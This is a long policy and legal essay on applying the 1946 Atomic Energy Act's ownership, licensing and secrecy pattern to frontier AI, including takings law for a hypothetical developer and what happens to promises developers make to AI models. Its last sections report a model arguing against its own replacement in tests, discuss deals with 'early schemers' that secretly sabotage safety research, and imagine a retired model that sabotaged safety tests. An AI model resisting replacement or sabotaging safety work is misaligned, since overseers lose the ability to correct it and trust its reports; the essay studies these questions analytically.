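Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a broader programme ten months earlier. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer would have to give the Secretary of Energy the code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

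The Energy Department would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The department would only study nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out. According to The Cairo Review, a later draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn uses the same words about nationalization.

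Under the bill, a developer may release its system once it is taking part in the programme and has handed over what the Secretary asked for. The Secretary has no express power to block a model that performs badly in the tests, so Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, overstates the bill's effect when he calls it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (quoted in Reason, 2025). Repeated requests for information could still delay a release.

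*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes almost the opposite point. The institute, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, values the bill as a foundation for later controls. Both sides may have been looking beyond the tests to what might follow. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and ways of monitoring large computers.

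The bill most resembles the 1946 licensing rules, although it would require developers to cooperate rather than to get official approval for the system. Its clause on weights resembles the Commission's right to demand technical information from licensees, except that the department would not have to pass the information on to competitors.

### Proposals for public ownership

Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, wrote in a 2023 Politico essay (republished by Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*) that the United States should nationalize the most advanced AI models, which he called the "nuclear reactors" of AI. He proposed a federal Humane AI Commission. He expected a pause to benefit China, and thought Congress could not write rules for systems that surprise even their own engineers. He compared leaving AI to large technology companies to Truman entrusting nuclear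 bombs to Westinghouse.

The Atomic Energy Commission relied heavily on companies like Westinghouse, which later worked for it. The history is therefore a precedent for public ownership with private operators. OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, describes the Commission's model the same way, but regards it as a mistake that held back innovation.

Jennings's objection to regulation is also a problem for his own plan. If nobody understands the models well enough to write rules for them, a commission that owned them might not understand them any better. But the commission could at least stop a project without first proving that a company had broken a rule.

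In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, asks why governments let private companies own a technology that its own developers warn is comparable to nuclear weapons. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. His proposal shares government ownership with the 1946 Act but almost nothing else, since the company would choose to sell and the new owner would be foreign. In 1946 Congress barred American firms from making plutonium abroad.

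The journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks the AI companies' owners make private control dangerous. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take the companies and pay their owners nothing. The 1946 Act is a poor precedent for that, because it promised owners just compensation. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 instead. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* recounts that officials threatened earlier in 2026 to use that law to make Anthropic accept their contract terms. But the law mainly lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which is far short of the power to take a company.

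In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose waiting for the companies to fail, then turning their research into something like national laboratories and running their data centres like public utilities. They want the models to be open and useful to the public, so they would adopt the 1946 Act's federal ownership without its secrecy.

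Their timing resembles that of 1946, when Congress acted before private companies had much to lose. A failed company's shares would be cheap. But the two writers also say that a leading model loses its value within months, so the government would mostly be acquiring staff. They would cut those employees' pay to civil-service levels and let anyone unhappy leave. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided the risk of losing staff over such pay cuts by leaving most of its workforce on contractors' payrolls.

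Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the public would receive part of the profits and enough votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. The government would own part of these companies but not the technology itself, so a firm outside the scheme could build the same kind of model. Ma (2026) reports in Fortune that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the idea, while Trump hinted that he liked it.

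Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said while answering questions on X during the weekend before 2 March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. He did not say whether he meant government ownership, funding or something else. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reports that he thought nationalization was not "super likely on the current trajectory" and favoured a close partnership instead. His remark was not a proposal, but it shows that the head of a leading developer does not find the idea of a government project absurd.

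### Objections to ownership

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both full nationalization and partial government stakes in AI companies. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, while under government ownership officials would have to choose which technical approaches and firms to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

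Thierer also warns that regulators end up protecting the companies they depend on. The R Street Institute essay cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board that controlled American airline routes and fares and decided that the only solution was to abolish the board. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because of a similar worry.

The objection is strong against a plan to run the whole industry but weaker against a commission meant to stop a few dangerous projects, because companies cannot rely on competition to learn that a product is catastrophic before it is too late.

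In The National Interest, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic hold up the 1954 Act as the model, arguing that a country facing a rival great power needs commercial development under clear federal rules. They open with Eisenhower's 1953 warning that the American nuclear monopoly was over. This helps their case, because keeping AI in government hands makes less sense once a rival has it too. But the 1954 Act kept reactor fuel publicly owned, and an AI regulator would start without that advantage. Thierer's warning about regulators would also apply to a single federal body.

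Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, partly accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She thinks both arrangements put too much responsibility on one person. But the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse a model, and she quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to public release. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats, and she thinks talk of a new Manhattan Project makes that harder because it suggests a race.

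Her argument leaves the question of ownership open. A public owner could release models more slowly, but a government that took over AI to win a race might release them faster.

### Scarce material, state origin and few sites

The government could enforce a ban on private plutonium because making plutonium required uranium, a reactor and a great deal of money. Once the government held a piece of plutonium, nobody else had it. Model weights are a computer file, so if an official took a copy, the developer would still have the original, and a thief who took another copy would have the whole model. To be the only holder, the government would have to make everyone else delete their copies and then check that they had.

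Powerful computer chips are a better match for uranium. They are expensive, few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them. The Hawley-Blumenthal threshold of 10²⁶ operations is in effect a rule about these chips. But the rule has gaps, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Daalder concedes that nuclear weapons need material and visible industrial plants, while the barriers around AI are falling "by the month".

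Federal ownership in 1946 also gave the United States some time, since the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-weight models, many of which anyone can run privately, only a few months behind the leading American companies' models. A federal monopoly on the best American weights might therefore lose much of its value within a year.

Nuclear technology in 1946 was also largely a government creation, whereas private investors have paid for most of the leading AI models. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the government might control AI companies, counts more than $1 trillion of private funding in AI and concludes that a takeover modeled on the Manhattan Project is unrealistic. Jennings replies that taxpayers paid for seventy years of the underlying research. That is a fair argument for giving the public some return. But most of that research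 was available to any company, so it gives the government a much weaker claim to a particular company's model than it had to Hanford, which the government built.

AI development most closely resembles the Commission's nuclear programme in its reliance on a small number of sites. The Commission had eight principal installations, and a small group of cloud companies runs many of the computers that train and serve leading AI models. The Cairo Review illustrates these companies' influence with a 2026 case in which Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and the government temporarily restricted access to the model. Officials could inspect a few dozen large data centres, but not the private computers on which people run downloaded models.

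So the ownership rules would be hard to transfer to AI, while licensing very large training runs looks more practical because it depends on equipment officials can find. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, takes a similar view in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). He thinks the comparison with fission "breaks down rather quickly", but that the institutions left over from the Manhattan Project could still help with AI. Both bills take that approach by giving the work to the Energy Department.

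### Where the bills stand as the 119th Congress ends

Neither bill has come close to passing. The American Institute of Physics's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the ATOMIC Act after its introduction. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. If this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

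Other bills have attracted more attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which has eleven co-sponsors from both parties. The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such veto. In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists.

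In the meantime, the government has relied on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can let officials examine new models for 30 days before release, according to The Cairo Review. The order rejected compulsory licensing.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Jacobs and Maloy have joined Representative Don Beyer in publishing an outline of a new proposal. The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

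## What a statute on the 1946 pattern would do to an AI developer's property and contracts

Suppose Congress copied the 1946 Act for artificial intelligence, and the new statute took effect on 1 January 2028. It would affect Northfield, a hypothetical AI developer whose figures are invented for this example. Northfield has trained one of the country's leading models, which thousands of businesses pay to use. It owns one large data centre, built with a $4 billion bank loan secured on the building, and rents the rest of its computing from a cloud company. Most of its 3,000 employees hold shares or share options. It also does joint research with an institute in Switzerland, and it has published a safety policy that lists the tests it will run before releasing a model.

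### Matching the clauses

Model weights would take the place of fissionable material. Under the new section 5, a federal commission would own the weights of every sufficiently powerful model, including models not yet trained. It could let Northfield keep a copy, but Northfield would no longer have title to it. After sixty days, it would be a crime to hold a copy without permission or to move one into or out of the country. Northfield would therefore have sixty days to move any backup it kept on a server in Ireland to the United States.

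In 1946 Congress also treated material "artificially enriched" with plutonium or uranium-235 as fissionable. The AI equivalent would be a model made by adapting Northfield's weights, and perhaps a smaller model trained on the answers of Northfield's model. If a hospital had adapted a copy of Northfield's model using its own records, the commission would own the adapted version too, though the hospital could claim compensation for its interest in it.

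Large data centres would take the place of production plants, which section 4 put under federal ownership unless they were small research facilities. Congress defined a production plant as any equipment "capable of" producing fissionable material. A plant at Oak Ridge could do little except separate isotopes, but a data centre that can train a leading model can also handle airline bookings or forecast the weather. A literal copy of the clause would therefore go much too far, giving the commission ownership of much of the cloud industry, unless Congress defined a plant by what its owner used it for.

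Advanced chips would count as source material. Mine owners kept title to their uranium but needed a licence to sell or export it, and the same would be true of Northfield and its chips. But Congress also counted any important component "especially designed" for a plant as a plant. A chip designed for training AI also fits that description, and on that reading the commission would own it. Uranium did not raise this problem because ore was clearly distinct from the machinery that processed it.

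Training methods would count both as inventions under section 11 and as Restricted Data under section 10. Selling access to the model would correspond to using atomic energy, which required a licence under section 7 and a wait of ninety days while Congress considered each new use. This delay did almost no harm in 1946, because there was no nuclear power business, but Northfield would have to disconnect every customer on 1 January and wait at least three months for permission to reconnect them.

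Congress also barred licences for any commercial use that produced fissionable material in the process. Under the same rule, Northfield could never get a licence for a service that adjusts the model for each customer, since every adjustment creates new weights. The commission would not need a licence, so it could keep the service going by running it itself.

### What would happen to Northfield's existing arrangements

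| Arrangement | 1946 clause | What would happen | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | None | Shareholders keep their shares, but the company loses its main assets | None directly; the company receives compensation for its property |
| Bank loan | Sections 4, 5 and 13 | Northfield still owes the money, but the bank loses its security | The bank can claim for its interest in the building |
| Leased computing | Sections 4 and 5 | The lease ends if the commission takes the cloud company's data centre | Usually none, unless Northfield has a property right in the facility or the commission takes over the lease |
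| Customer contracts | Section 7 | Northfield cannot lawfully perform them without a licence | Usually none |
| Employees' shares and options | None | They lose value along with the company | None |
| Employees' access to their work | Section 10(b)(5) | The FBI must investigate them first | None |
| Research with the Swiss institute | Sections 5(a)(3) and 10 | Most of the exchange stops | None |
| Published safety policy | None | Northfield loses control of the model, and the commission sets its own standards | None |

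The commission would take Northfield's assets but not its shares, whereas Senator Sanders wants the government to take half the stock. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that taking stock without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem, because stock is private property. A statute on the 1946 pattern would avoid this objection by paying the company for what it took. Shareholders could still lose most of their money, since their shares would be worth only Northfield's compensation and whatever it could earn as a contractor, minus its debts.

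Employees might lose access to their own work. If the company became the commission's contractor, a literal copy of section 10 would keep almost all 3,000 of them away from the model until the FBI had investigated them. Manhattan Project staff could keep working in the meantime because they already had access to secrets, but few of the company's employees would have had such access. If the FBI cleared fifty people a week, the last employees would return after more than a year.

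Employees might keep more of their salaries than of their shares. Schneier and Sanders expect them to give up "hypothetical billions in equity" under public ownership and would also put them on civil-service pay. The 1946 Act did not require that pay cut. Section 12 let the Commission ignore the civil-service scales when it needed to, and its contractors employed most of the workforce anyway.

The statute would block cooperation under the research agreement with the Swiss institute, as the 1946 Act did under the wartime agreements with Britain. Northfield could not send the institute a copy of the model or help it train one in Switzerland. Sharing a training method would also be legally risky, because the 1946 ban on disclosing Restricted Data covered disclosures that would help any foreign nation, and a Swiss research project might well benefit Switzerland.

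Northfield's safety policy would bind nobody once the commission owned the model. The Cairo Review notes that policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger controls on more dangerous models, already bring company rules closer to state control. But the commission would write its own rules and could use a model that Northfield's policy would have barred from use. If Northfield had promised to publish its test results, keeping that promise might be a crime, because the results could be Restricted Data.

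### Why most contracts would end without payment

The main rule on contracts comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923). In 1917 Omnia held a contract to buy steel plate from a Pittsburgh steelmaker below the market price. Before any deliveries, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output of plate and told it not to fill Omnia's order, threatening to take over the whole plant if it tried. Omnia claimed a loss of $990,000.

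The Court accepted that the contract was property and that the government would have had to pay for taking it. But it held that the government had taken only the steel, and that the contract was "not appropriated but ended". The justices reasoned that a contract consists of the parties' obligations to each other, and the government had acquired neither the steelmaker's obligation to Omnia nor Omnia's right to enforce it. They also worried about the cost, because the government had taken over railways, shipyards and telephone lines during the war, and on Omnia's theory it would have owed money for every contract this disrupted.

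Northfield's customers would be in much the same position as Omnia. The government would pay Northfield for the model but would not pay a bank that had built its customer service around it. The bank probably could not sue Northfield either. The Court cited an English case in which the government had requisitioned wheat that was already sold. The sellers owed the buyer nothing because their failure to deliver was not their fault.

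Northfield itself would be in Omnia's position if the commission took the cloud company's data centre. Northfield might do better if its lease gave it a right in the building or equipment. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), the paper company had leased the right to draw 730 cubic feet of water a second from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. In 1918 the government diverted the water to generate electricity for war industries, and the paper company's mill went without it for almost ten months. The Court ruled that the government owed the paper company compensation because the water right was real estate under New York law.

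Northfield would therefore have a better chance of compensation for a lease on a particular hall of computers than for a contract for a million hours of computing on whatever machines the cloud company has free. The government would also owe Northfield money if it took over the contract itself. In a 1924 shipbuilding case, the U.S. Supreme Court required payment because a federal agency had taken the buyer's place and gained from the low price the buyer had agreed to.

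A more recent case, *Huntleigh USA Corporation v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2008), shows that *Omnia* is still a serious obstacle. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress moved airport screening from private contractors to a federal agency, and Huntleigh, a screening company, lost contracts with about 75 airlines at some 35 airports. Congress had promised compensation if the agency took over a contract, but the agency did the work itself instead. The court decided that Huntleigh was owed nothing, even for its goodwill. Northfield would have a somewhat better argument, because the court reasoned that Congress had regulated the airlines rather than the screeners, while a statute on the 1946 pattern would regulate Northfield directly.

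These decisions give a government a financial reason to end contracts instead of taking them over. If Northfield had a cheap five-year computing contract and the commission took it over, the commission would owe Northfield compensation for losing the low price. If the commission bought the data centre and let the contract fail, it might owe Northfield nothing.

Congress could offer more generous compensation. *United States v. Carver* quotes a shipping statute from the First World War that provided for just compensation whenever the government cancelled, modified, suspended or requisitioned a contract. Congress did not write anything that broad in 1946.

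Northfield's contracts with the government would probably be safer than its private ones. The Federal Circuit had found a taking when Congress changed agreements between the federal housing department and property owners in a way that ended the owners' right to pay off their mortgages early. In *Huntleigh*, it distinguished that case because Huntleigh had no agreement with the government. But compensation for a cancelled contract would not cover all the profit Northfield had hoped to make. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that compensation should be based on the contract's value when the government cancels it. The contract's likely profits affect that value, but a buyer would pay less than the total profit it might bring.

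### Patents and trade secrets

Losing its patents would hardly hurt Northfield, which relies mainly on keeping its methods and weights secret. To patent a training method, it would have to publish it, and a rival could then use the method inside a private data centre, where Northfield would struggle to detect the copying. Under the new statute, Northfield would also have few rivals left to exclude, because the commission would own the plants and control all large training runs.

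The duty to report inventions would matter more, because Northfield would have to give the commission a complete description of methods it had spent years keeping secret. If the commission used them without formally taking them, Northfield could apply for an award, but the commission would not have to grant it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) would help Northfield claim more than that. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. Congress let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and let it disclose much of the data to the public. The Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable because other people do not have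 it, so disclosure can destroy the owner's property even if the owner can still use the information.

But the Court limited Monsanto's claim to data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law expressly promised to protect trade secrets. Before then, the agency had made no such promise. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew how the agency might use its data and chose to submit them anyway.

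Northfield's existing methods would not fit exactly into any of these periods. Its claim to them would be stronger than Monsanto's, because Monsanto gave up its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, whereas Northfield would have to hand over methods it had developed before the statute and might get no licence in return. Its claim to methods developed after 2028 would be much weaker, because it would have known the rules when it paid for the work.

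The government could argue that AI had attracted so much public concern that no developer could reasonably expect to keep its secrets. The Court used similar reasoning about pesticide data from before 1972. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, wrote that she was "frankly puzzled" by it. She pointed out that the industry was still heavily regulated after 1972, so if heavy regulation had made it unreasonable for Monsanto to expect secrecy before then, it was just as unreasonable afterward. Northfield would be safer if it had shown officials its methods during voluntary safety tests under a written promise of confidentiality, because it could then claim to have relied on a guarantee like Monsanto's.

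xAI is already using the takings argument against a much milder law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company claims that this requirement takes its trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be. According to Lawfare, a federal court refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. xAI has appealed. Northfield could more easily show a threat to its secrets, since it would have to give a complete description of its methods. But the commission could reply that a description kept in a federal safe is still secret from competitors. Northfield would have a stronger case if the commission gave the description to a rival it had hired to run the data centres.

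### Pricing weights that lose value within months

Courts usually value property on the day the government takes it. Model weights are harder to value this way than uranium because a newer model can make them obsolete within months. Schneier and Sanders add that the leading models are much alike, which holds down prices, and that competitors give similar models away.

One way to price the weights is to add up what they would have earned. Suppose they would have brought in a profit of *m* in the first month, and the profit then fell by a fraction *d* every month. Ignoring interest, their value is

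*m* + *m*(1 − *d*) + *m*(1 − *d*)² + … = *m* / *d*

If the first month's profit is $300 million and it falls by 15 per cent a month, the weights are worth $2 billion. Northfield's expert might estimate a monthly fall of 10 per cent, which gives $3 billion, and the commission's expert might estimate 25 per cent, which gives $1.2 billion. Nobody could check either estimate against later sales, because the commission would have taken the model off the market. Northfield would at least have records of customers and prices up to the taking, which Fermi and his colleagues never had for their patent.

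The commission might prefer to pay what it would cost to train an equally good model. That cost falls as training becomes more efficient, so the payment could be low. The commission could also argue that nobody would pay much for a model only slightly better than a free one. A developer that had already published its weights might have almost nothing to claim compensation for, since the Court said in *Monsanto* that an owner who publicly discloses a trade secret loses the property right in it.

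The order in which the government acted would also affect the price. On the middle estimate, Northfield's weights would be worth only about $750 million if the statute took effect six months later. Northfield would have earned the other $1.25 billion from customers by then, so it would not be worse off.

A ban on sales followed by a taking would be much harsher. In 1946 Congress let the Commission add new materials to the fissionable category at any time, and their owners became entitled to payment only then. If a commission refused Northfield a licence and waited six months to claim its weights, it would pay for an old model that had earned nothing in the meantime. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the government's own project, but the commission could reply that competitors' newer models had caused Northfield's loss.

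Congress might also tell the commission to reduce the price. In his argument for taking AI stock, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, Sanders says the companies built their models from the creative work of millions of people without permission or payment. The 1946 Act required the Commission to consider how far federal research money had paid for a patented invention, and a new statute could add unpaid training data as a factor. A court might reject the deduction, because just compensation normally depends on what the owner has lost. The writers and artists would receive the money saved only if Congress separately provided for it.

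The biggest dispute would probably be over the value of the company's hoped-for future profits. Suppose investors valued Northfield at $100 billion the day before the statute took effect, while its weights, methods, data centre and chips were together worth $25 billion. Most of the remaining $75 billion would reflect hopes of profits from models it had not yet trained. The gap could be much larger for real companies. Schneier and Sanders report talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed in June 2026 to go public.

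Northfield would argue that it should be compensated for its prospects along with its assets. It could cite an older case in which the government took a lock and dam on the Monongahela River and had to pay for the owner's right to collect tolls as well as the structure. But the Court in *Omnia* treated that right as part of the property, and it would be hard to say the same of a model that did not yet exist.

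According to the Federal Circuit, courts have awarded compensation for the value of an established customer base when the government took a business temporarily, but not when it took one permanently. If the commission ran Northfield for two years and then returned it, the commission might owe money for lost customers that it would not owe if it kept the company's operations for good.

### Where today's courts might refuse

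Section 5 of the 1946 Act required just compensation for any interest in a production plant that the Commission took, so a statute that copied it would give Northfield and its bank a claim for the data centre. If Congress left out that requirement, a court would probably order payment anyway. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that owners can seek compensation under the Tucker Act, a general law on money claims against the United States, unless Congress has withdrawn that right. The Court also noted that earlier decisions had treated lenders' liens as property, which would help Northfield's bank.

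The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected the argument that a federal scheme could override Monsanto's property rights under Missouri law. The Court said that if Congress could do that, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality". Congress therefore could not avoid paying for secret weights by declaring that they had always been public property. The 1946 system of optional awards for unpatented inventions would be vulnerable for the same reason, at least where the inventor had kept the invention as a trade secret.

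Courts have also become more willing to treat a severe regulation as a taking. They may order compensation if a rule removes all of a property's economic value. If some value remains, they consider the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of government action. A Northfield data centre that could no longer train or run large models could still do other computing, so the company would have to argue from those three factors and could easily lose.

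A developer that won full compensation would probably still not get its weights back. A lower court had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using and disclosing Monsanto's data, but the Supreme Court ruled that the order was a mistake because Monsanto could sue for money instead.

Northfield might block parts of the statute on other grounds. A modern court might object if Congress let a commission decide which models it owned without setting clear limits. The secrecy clause would be even more vulnerable. If Congress made "all data" on training large models Restricted Data, the rule would cover textbooks and thousands of published research papers until the commission released them. Judge Warren stopped a magazine from describing a hydrogen bomb, but a judge today would need a much better reason to stop a university from teaching students how to train a neural network.

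## What the same statute would do to promises made to AI models

At least one frontier AI developer has made promises to its models, and researchers have proposed more generous ones. A statute like the 1946 Act would give the models to a federal commission that had made none of these promises.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic retires older Claude models because the cost of keeping models available grows with their number. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The promise also covers models that Anthropic makes significant use of internally from then on.

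Anthropic also promised that when it retired a model, it would interview the model about its development and use and keep a record of the answers. It would ask about the model's preferences for future models, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its own retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

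Anthropic gave safety as one reason for its commitment to preserve model weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against its own replacement, and it behaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it no ethical means of resisting. Anthropic also said that retirement might harm the models themselves, which it called its most speculative reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

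Anthropic repeated the promise, with an exception, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants Claude to have. The company promises to keep the weights "for as long as Anthropic exists", except in extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete them. It will also try to find a way to preserve them if it ceases to exist, and hopes to revive retired models if that would do right by them. It hopes that people will one day treat AI systems with appropriate care, but writes that it "cannot promise this future to Claude."

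Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users. In its retirement interviews, the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes clear that the company is not committing to do the same for every model.

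### Proposals to pay models for honesty

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose offering deals to models that secretly work against their developer but are too weak to take control of anything important. Such a model can expect a more capable one to replace it soon, so it may have little to gain from keeping its secret. The developer could offer it a reward for revealing its aims, pointing out security holes and no longer sabotaging safety research.

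The reward would be a donation to an outside foundation, earmarked for that model's interests. A third party would probably hold most of the money in escrow until the conditions for payment were met. Years later, better tools might show whether the model had kept its side of the deal, so somebody would have to store the model's weights and the records of what it did.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden also proposes compensating models that suffered because they helped people, especially if somebody had deceived them. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that any offer is another test. He therefore suggests that a developer choose an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that the developer would place only beside true statements.

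Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. The company would keep the weights of every model it deployed, unless the model asked otherwise. It would also keep the prompts from experiments in which it had deceived a model. A compliance officer would publish a report every quarter. The rule on compensation is more cautious, as the company intends to pay it only if doing so does not significantly harm its other interests.

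No model could enforce any of these promises in court, with or without a new statute. AI systems are not legal persons, and Forethought points out that no law prevents people from defrauding them. A model has to rely on the developer being willing and able to keep its promises.

### Who would decide what happens to the weights

Suppose Northfield, the hypothetical developer, had adopted all of these policies. In 2027 it retired a model called Cedar and promised to keep its weights. It also promised $10 million for Cedar's benefit if Cedar revealed how it had sabotaged safety tests, which it did. The new statute took effect on 1 January 2028.

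The commission would now own Cedar's weights, so it would decide whether to keep them, run them or delete them. Section 12 of the 1946 Act let the Commission dispose of property as it thought desirable when national security called for special treatment. A new commission with that power could delete Cedar as too dangerous to store. It could also use Cedar for weapons research, even if Cedar had objected to that work in its retirement interview.

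Northfield's promise would not bind the commission. Congress transferred the government's own contracts to the Commission in section 9, and the government was never a party to Northfield's arrangement with Cedar.

If Northfield secretly kept a copy of Cedar to honour its promise, the people responsible could go to prison for up to five years. The commission could let Northfield store the weights, but under the 1946 rules the commission would have to take them back if the company used them for a purpose it had not disclosed. Running Cedar for research might be allowed, but giving paying customers access to it, as Anthropic did with Opus 3, would require a licence.

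Anthropic might not have broken its promise in this situation. The 2025 promise lasts for the lifetime of the company, and a statute modeled on the 1946 Act would take the weights but leave the company in existence. Read literally, the promise would still apply when Anthropic could no longer keep it. The exception in the constitution mentions a legal duty to delete weights, which is different from a duty to hand them over, but a federal takeover would surely count as an extreme case and excuse the company, though the model would be no safer.

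The constitution also contains something like an exchange. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate efforts to oversee and correct Claude. In turn, Anthropic will try to explain its reasoning, ask for Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and give it more autonomy as trust grows. After a takeover, the commission would have the power to correct Claude, but these obligations would remain with Anthropic, which would no longer control it.

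If a commission lawfully took Claude's weights, it would also be unclear whose oversight Claude should accept. Anthropic treats government regulation as a legitimate influence on its own decisions, and tells Claude that people who have stolen its weights have no legitimate authority over it. Neither position clearly covers a commission that holds the weights lawfully and does more than regulate Anthropic.

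### Secrecy would make promises harder to check

Cedar's retirement interview would probably contain Restricted Data, since Northfield had asked the model about its own development. So would the records showing how Cedar had sabotaged the tests. The foundation's trustees would need the commission's permission and an FBI investigation before they could see either. The compliance officer could no longer publish a full quarterly report. An employee who told a newspaper that the commission had deleted Cedar might commit a crime if the story revealed restricted details.

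Secrecy would also make it harder for later models to learn whether people keep such promises. Forethought wants companies to adopt honesty policies early so that public discussion of them builds up on the internet, where models may encounter it in training. A developer would find it hard to fake years of such discussion. If the commission kept its dealings with models secret, a later model would have little evidence except what the commission told it.

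The honesty string creates a worse problem, because an official could use it to tell a lie that the models would be unusually likely to believe. Northfield would have trained its models to believe statements that came with the string, and the commission would acquire those models without having promised to use the string truthfully. Northfield could reduce this danger by training its models to treat the string as meaningless if the company lost control of them, but it would have to do so before the takeover.

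A truthful announcement of the takeover might not work either. A message telling a model that a federal commission now owns it, and that the promises made to it still hold, looks very much like the invented situations that developers use in tests.

The 1946 secrecy clause would at least not stop officials from being honest with a model, because it prohibited disclosing Restricted Data to "any individual or person", and a model is probably neither.

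### No compensation for the model

The same definition of "person" would probably exclude Cedar from compensation. Section 18 lists individuals, corporations, trusts, estates, governments and several other kinds of organisation, and ends with "or other entity", which a lawyer for Cedar could argue includes an AI model. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to those named, and everything on this list is a human being or something humans set up to act for them. The definition of "person" also determines who can break the law, so a court that counted Cedar as a person would have to consider whether Cedar could commit crimes under the statute.

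Even if Cedar won that argument, it would still have to show that it had lost property. Northfield owned the weights, and Cedar had only a promise about them. Britain was in a similar position in 1946, when it had been promised information but owned nothing that Congress took. Northfield could claim compensation for the weights, but it might get very little because a retired model earns nothing, and it would not have to spend any of the money on Cedar.

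### Money set aside for a model

Sections 5 and 11 covered nuclear materials, plants and inventions but not cash, so the $10 million would not automatically go to the commission. What happened to it would depend mainly on who held it.

If Northfield had only set the money aside in its own accounts, the money would still belong to Northfield. The directors could use it to repay the bank loan or spend it on something else, and Cedar could not sue them. If Northfield went bankrupt, the money would go to its creditors, and Cedar would not be one of them.

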